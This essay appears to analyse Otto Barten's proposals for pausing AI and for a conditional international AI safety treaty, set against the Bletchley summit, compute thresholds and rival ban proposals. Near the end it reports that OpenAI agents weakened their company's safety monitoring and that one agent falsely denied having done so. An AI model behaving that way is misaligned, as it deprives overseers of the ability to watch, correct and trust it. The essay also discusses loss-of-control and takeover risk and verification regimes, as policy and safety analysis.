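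Barten had listed two further problems in 2020. The first was that if training stops while chips keep improving, AI may advance faster and more dangerously once the pause ends. The second was that a pause that binds only the most careful developers could make matters worse. He proposed a global treaty to address the second problem, but admitted that the first needed more thought. Hardware regulation might help with the first if it also slowed the accumulation of powerful chips, but Barten and Meindertsma did not discuss this.

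They set strict conditions for resuming. Regulators would have to be convinced that training and deploying a particular model risked neither an uncontrolled intelligence explosion nor a takeover. Someone would also have to solve technical alignment decisively, and address how to aggregate different values and deal with unforeseen side effects. People have argued about values for thousands of years, so this pause could easily become permanent.

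Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, objected that a company would not know what it had to do to be allowed to continue. Meindertsma conceded that the conditions were vague, but replied that a pause can be reversed, unlike the arrival of superhuman intelligence. PauseAI wanted AI to be "provably safe", but he did not know whether anyone could build such a system. Barten later suggested to Fleming that AI companies might continue if they could guarantee a risk of loss of control about as low as the meltdown risk required of nuclear reactors, which is below 0.0001%, or one in a million, per year. Nobody knows how to calculate the risk of losing control of AI, and Barten did not claim to know how companies could make it that low.

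### What the Bletchley summit produced

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, about fifteen weeks after the July article. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentions problems of control. They did not sign a treaty, and the declaration is non-binding and sets no limit on training.

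The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the practical results. The countries supported a scientific report on advanced AI under Yoshua Bengio. Some agreed with companies on state-led testing of the next models before release, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. Participants deferred "more ambitious policies" to the next summits in South Korea and France. These included legally binding commitments and a requirement to prove that models above certain capability thresholds are safe before deployment.

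Governments had taken up the danger Barten was warning about, but had not adopted his remedy. Meindertsma objected that testing models before release still lets a company create a dangerous one, which someone may steal or which may cause harm inside the laboratory.

### From "pause now" to "pause when"

On 16 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, Barten wrote in *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* that a pause would be necessary if AI kept improving without a satisfactory plan for alignment. Governments would have to impose it when AI's capabilities reached "near-takeover levels". He no longer demanded a ban on AI above the level of GPT-4.

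Until then, he wanted governments to prepare by officially acknowledging the existential risk, setting up AI safety institutes, planning for the most important scenarios and publishing their strategies. He wanted countries to agree on licences for developers, evaluations of models, tracking of AI hardware and greater liability for laboratories, with an international agency to oversee these measures. The scientific report from Bletchley should develop into a panel like the one on climate change, in which researchers set out where they agree and why they differ. He also wanted to exclude copyrighted material from training, which has little to do with takeover but might slow the companies down.

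These measures were much easier for a government to accept than an immediate ban, and most would be useful even if a pause never came. Barten did not explain in the article why he dropped the GPT-4 limit. He later told Fleming that it might be too early for an international pause, since so few Americans were aware of the extinction risk. He also saw an advantage in a treaty that takes effect only when capabilities come too close to loss of control, because people would keep the benefits of AI progress until then.

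In April 2024 his former co-author Meindertsma agreed that one should not pause too early, but wanted to stop at once because he put the chance that the next training run would create a dangerous AI above 1%. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog. The post *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* raises the political objection that AI may by then have changed society so much that today's plans no longer work. It concedes, however, that job losses could make the public far more willing to stop AI.

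The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models when to pause AI from the point of view of people alive today, who would miss out on AGI's benefits if the delay were long. Under many assumptions, he finds that the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. That pause would come too late for Barten, because the dangerous system would already exist.

Barten told Fleming that governments should leave a large safety margin, because people are unlikely to know exactly where loss of control begins. They should draw their red lines well before that point, based on capabilities such as hacking, manipulation, long-term planning and self-improvement. But a wider margin brings the pause sooner, and with a wide enough margin "pause when" means pausing now. Barten admitted that researchers had done surprisingly little to link levels of capability to particular threats,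 so governments had no good way of telling how wide the margin should be.

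## The conditional treaty, its design and its reception

Shortly after Donald Trump won the November 2024 US presidential election, Barten turned "pause when" into a treaty proposal. In *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, published in TIME, he proposed that a group of states including at least the United States and China agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI gets too close to loss of control. AI safety institutes would decide when that point had been reached. He chose them because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, do not depend on the AI companies. Once the most powerful states had signed, they would have an interest in checking on each other and in stopping anyone else from building uncontrollable AI.

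Barten took the mechanism from "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal Science that year. Companies or states make these commitments in advance but have to act on them only if testers find a specified dangerous capability.

PauseAI wanted a treaty that would immediately pause AI development worldwide. Barten wrote that many people find this politically unpalatable, because AGI may still be far off and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who had compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Barten replied that technology can advance suddenly. Another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, might let a company reach AGI in a few months of training, too little time to negotiate a treaty.

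Barten argued in a May 2025 podcast interview, *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten*, that people who doubt AI will become capable enough to trigger a halt have no rational reason to oppose the treaty, because if they are right the halt never comes. This is the best argument for making the treaty conditional, but it goes too far, because in the detailed version of the treaty, audits and inspections would begin long before any halt. LeCun could reasonably object to paying for inspections to guard against a technology that doesn't exist yet.

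### One in 50,000 a year

Under Barten's proposal, companies could still develop more general AI if they demonstrated to a regulator that their model's risk of loss of control was below, "say, 0.002% per year". He described this as the threshold people accept for nuclear reactors. It equals 1 in 50,000 a year, or about 0.1% over 50 years. Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk from AI over the next century is equivalent to about 0.1% a year, some fifty times the limit.

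Barten's figures for reactors vary widely. Around the same time, he gave Fleming a limit of one in a million, which is 20 times stricter than the figure in TIME. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which sets out the treaty in detail, cites an American regulatory goal of less than 0.01% a year for damage to a reactor's core. That is five times looser than the TIME figure and amounts to about 0.5% over 50 years.

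The comparison with reactors also understates the danger of AI. A core can melt without killing anyone nearby, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, whereas loss of control over AI might kill everyone. If it did, an annual risk of 0.002% would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Barten's limit also applies to each model separately. If 100 models each just met it, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 0.2% a year and almost 10% over 50 years. So a treaty would need to limit the total risk as well.

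Companies could not prove compliance from experience either. To be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in 50,000 years of operation, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of operation without an accident, added up over all comparable models. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the accident rate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but nobody has a comparable method for neural networks.

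### What states would have to do

Rebecca Scholefield of the Observatory, the independent researcher Samuel Martin and Barten wrote their paper after reviewing proposals published since 2023. Their treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models. They widened the trigger from loss of control to any unacceptable risk, including other malfunctions and malicious use. This could make the halt come much earlier, since a model might help someone make a biological weapon long before it could escape human control.

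The safety institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. A model that crossed the threshold would come under supervision, but its training could continue. The institutes or other public bodies would then test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.

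Accredited private auditors would examine the company itself, including its information security, risk management and "safety culture". Information security matters because thieves who copy a model can remove its safety filters. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much computation each customer uses, which would make it harder to train a large model unnoticed on rented chips.

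States would check on each other by tracing chips through customs and financial records, looking for data centres by satellite and through energy use, and carrying out inspections, some at short notice. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible methods and tracking devices in the chips the least feasible.

Who can pause development is less clear. Scholefield and colleagues' abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but under the provisions the institutes only determine that a risk is unacceptable, and states have to enforce the pause. An American institute could find an American model too dangerous and still depend on the White House to stop it. The provisions also contain no rule for disagreements between the American and Chinese institutes.

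Several earlier proposals would let one international laboratory train models that nobody else may train. Scholefield and colleagues reject this exemption. This is sensible if the main danger is loss of control, because an international laboratory could also lose control of its models. But it removes the shared research project, which they had listed as one of the incentives for states to join.

### Where the threshold might be

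Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number for the compute threshold. The thresholds in the proposals and laws they review range from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100,000. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil proposed the lowest. Tolga Bilge drafted a treaty with several levels, and Robert Trager and colleagues proposed licences for large training runs. The table applies each threshold to one training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

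| Threshold (FLOP) | Proposal or law | A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | 30,000 times the threshold |
| 10^23 | Bilge | 300 times the threshold, and forbidden, since he bans everything above 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | 30 times the threshold |
| 10^25 | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 3 times the threshold; the EU presumes "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | Biden's executive order; SB-1047 | Below the threshold |

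The same run would be illegal under Bilge's treaty but exempt from the two American measures. Neither measure is in force, because SB-1047 never became law and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A fixed threshold would soon be out of date, but without even a starting value, a government cannot tell how many companies it would be supervising.

### When the tests settle nothing

Scholefield and colleagues concede that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, and quote Britain's own institute saying so. Small changes to a prompt can change the result, and nobody can foresee every way in which AI might do harm. They also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur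 make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

If testers find a model good at hacking and long-term planning but cannot tell whether it would resist being switched off, the provisions give two different answers about what should happen next. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, so a model they are unsure about should not continue. But states must ensure a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which here they have not done. Scholefield and colleagues say that how much developers should have to prove is a matter of debate. Miotti and Wasil put the burden on the developer, as in other dangerous industries, but admit that developers cannot yet show how their systems reach conclusions.

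The treaty's effect depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If companies have to prove safety, hardly any model above the compute threshold could pass, and the conditional treaty becomes an immediate pause at that threshold. If the institutes have to prove danger, companies can keep training until the danger is obvious, which may be too late. A workable compromise would require the institutes to show that a model has crossed a red line, such as a certain level of hacking ability, and then require the company to show that it can control the model.

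### A treaty or voluntary standards

The review also covers researchers who think a treaty is the wrong instrument. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and Huw Roberts and colleagues, argue that the great powers compete too fiercely, regulate AI too differently and take too long to ratify treaties. They would strengthen existing organisations and voluntary standards, which might later lead to binding agreements. *International Treaties have mostly Failed to Produce their Intended Effects*, a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, supports some of this caution, although agreements on trade and finance, and those with enforcement mechanisms, did better.

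Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders. That makes a treaty desirable but doesn't show that countries would agree to one. Barten makes the stronger argument that the United States and China may each be willing to stop only if the other does. A voluntary standard is weakest in that situation, because the leading country has the most to lose by stopping.

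In a May 2025 South China Morning Post article, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, Barten urged Xi Jinping and Trump to sign a conditional treaty. A year later the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, ending a two-year freeze, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, not an arms-control negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called a grand bargain on AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable", but recommended narrow talks on the most extreme risks, which both sides now take seriously. Barten's treaty also focuses narrowly on extreme risks, but it would go well beyond talks because it includes inspections.

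### Clickbait and the brink

Fourteen minutes after Barten reposted his article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named harfe made the first objection, that it was clickbait to announce "There Is a Solution" and then leave the crucial details to safety institutes. Barten replied that the title was TIME's and renamed the post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (Otto, 2024). He still believed there was a solution, but said he was only outlining it and that others would have to fill in a lot, including when to pause.

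The complaint about the title was fair. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* defends the approach by arguing that governments can start negotiating before they settle the details, as long as they agree on what they want to prevent. This argument works well for a ban on unsafe superintelligence but less well for Barten's treaty, because the timing of the halt is more than a detail when it distinguishes his treaty from PauseAI's.

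A LessWrong commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there, and how exactly states would verify compliance. The 2025 paper answers the second question in some detail but does much less to answer the first, since it leaves the institutes to set the safety margin.

Another forum user, Matrice Jacobine, objected to Barten's hopes for Trump. Barten had written that people close to Trump, such as his daughter Ivanka and Elon Musk, recognised the risk. Jacobine replied that Trump's and Ivanka's views came largely from an argument that America must win the race with China to build AGI, which a treaty is supposed to prevent. Barten did not disagree, but thought that people who take AGI seriously often begin to worry about it too. Jacobine pointed to accelerationists and AI hawks as large groups who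 had not begun to worry.

The paper had a friendlier reception. PipFoweraker, commenting on *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025), called the paper excellent but warned that dominant powers rarely give up an advantage, as the negotiations on carbon emissions had shown. On the podcast, Barten reported "giant support" for some kind of treaty among people who work on existential risk, but said that PauseAI and the protest group StopAI did not share his interest in making it conditional. This was his impression, and he had no survey to support it.

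The podcast's hosts were more doubtful. One asked whether states would sign anything before an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and Barten was not sure. When he cited nuclear weapons as a relative success for treaties, the host answered that the world had survived several near misses by luck and that, unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI gets cheaper every year. Barten agreed that governments could not control individuals at their computers, and wanted governments to regulate chip factories and their suppliers instead.

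### Forbidding superintelligence in advance

The most detailed rival proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China stop dangerous development now and keep today's safe applications. Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary*, training above 10^22 FLOP would require monitoring and the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, and training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the table would be 30 times the upper limit. About 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so it would be illegal to train another model with as much compute as GPT-4.

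States would also move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities. This limit makes sense because 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP if each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The agreement also restricts research into more efficient training because, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also points out, a limit on computation alone would not stop progress. The Observatory's treaty has no such restrictions and relies on the institutes to keep lowering the threshold.

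Under MIRI's agreement, nobody has to recognise the last safe moment to stop, but someone eventually has to use the same imperfect tests to decide when it is safe to start again. In a debate under *New report*, one participant responded to the complaint that the agreement has no exit plan by saying its governing body could make that decision once people produced credible safety cases. While the ban lasts, a mistaken judgement deprives the world of new medicines and economic growth, whereas under Barten's treaty it could let through a model that nobody can stop.

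MIRI's approach would require far more of governments. It would allow signatories, as a last resort, to attack facilities developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist.

ControlAI also wants a ban. In 2024 Barten had named Miotti among those thinking along similar lines. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no technical solution is in sight and that governments should prohibit superintelligence at home and then internationally, with sanctions and export controls against anyone who tries to build it. Unlike Miotti's earlier treaty, the article contains no threshold. Regulators would still have to decide which training runs lead towards superintelligence, which leaves much of Barten's problem unsolved.

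All these schemes become harder to enforce the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines verified pauses such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed five-year pause, and points out that countries keep accumulating computing power while they comply. Suppose a secret programme with 1% of a country's chips needs two years to catch up with the best paused model. If the country doubles its chips every year, then two years later a programme with 1% of them would need only six months.

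### Who would decide, and how close is AI?

Barten's article mentioned an AI safety institute in China. In March 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that China had no official one, but that five organisations together covered similar functions. In May he called for China to be included in the international network of institutes. By then Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

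The institutes' lack of power matters more than their new names. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, developers were giving the institutes access voluntarily. In 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks, Trump ordered reviews of new models before release, but according to Miotti these were also voluntary. The administration then used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable Mythos and its public version, Fable 5. A government can therefore stop a model quickly if it wants to, but the administration's decision covered the use of finished models and gave no institute the right to halt training.

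The assumption that institutes would have the expertise has held up better. Carnegie reports that Shanghai AI Lab, one of the five Chinese organisations, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's.

Barten also assumed in 2024 that all AI at the time was "far below" the level of loss of control. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. According to ABC News, OpenAI then described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of these agents falsely denied having done so. These incidents were not loss of control in Barten's sense, since OpenAI discovered them and could still intervene. But an agent that weakens its own monitoring makes intervention harder, so "far below" no longer seems a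 safe description.

Barten's own view has also changed. In the 2025 interview he said that even as king of the world he would have a hard time pausing AI, because it was probably not yet at a dangerous level. In 2026, commenting on LessWrong as otto.barten, he wrote that the Observatory would happily sign up for an unconditional pause, but that there was no appetite for either a conditional or an unconditional one.

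### Filling in the gaps

The Observatory has since worked on several of the questions the paper left open. In January 2026, it and PauseAI launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI's progress on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and manipulation and connects them to four takeover scenarios. It is also reviewing, with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, how researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The three organisations' *Solving the Right Problem* states that the field has no consolidated overview of this, which is close to the gap Barten had described to Fleming.

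*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) deals with enforcement. It starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. States therefore have to prevent people from acquiring such capacity unsupervised, find what is already hidden, and keep supervised capacity from escaping. Each policy has an "enforcement breaking point", the size of training run below which it stops working. At the same chip speed as before, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips, which are hard to hide. A run of 10^23 FLOP over the same period takes about 29, which would fit in an ordinary office building. A conditional treaty could therefore fail even if the institutes chose the right moment, because a dangerous model might by then need too few chips for anyone to find.

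In his 2026 comments, Barten wrote that the quality of evaluations was not the crux for regulation, and that the money spent on them should have gone to raising awareness and lobbying. He may be right about the politics, since a good evaluation is unlikely to change the mind of a government that doesn't want to stop. But governments that signed his treaty would need good evaluations to know when to stop.
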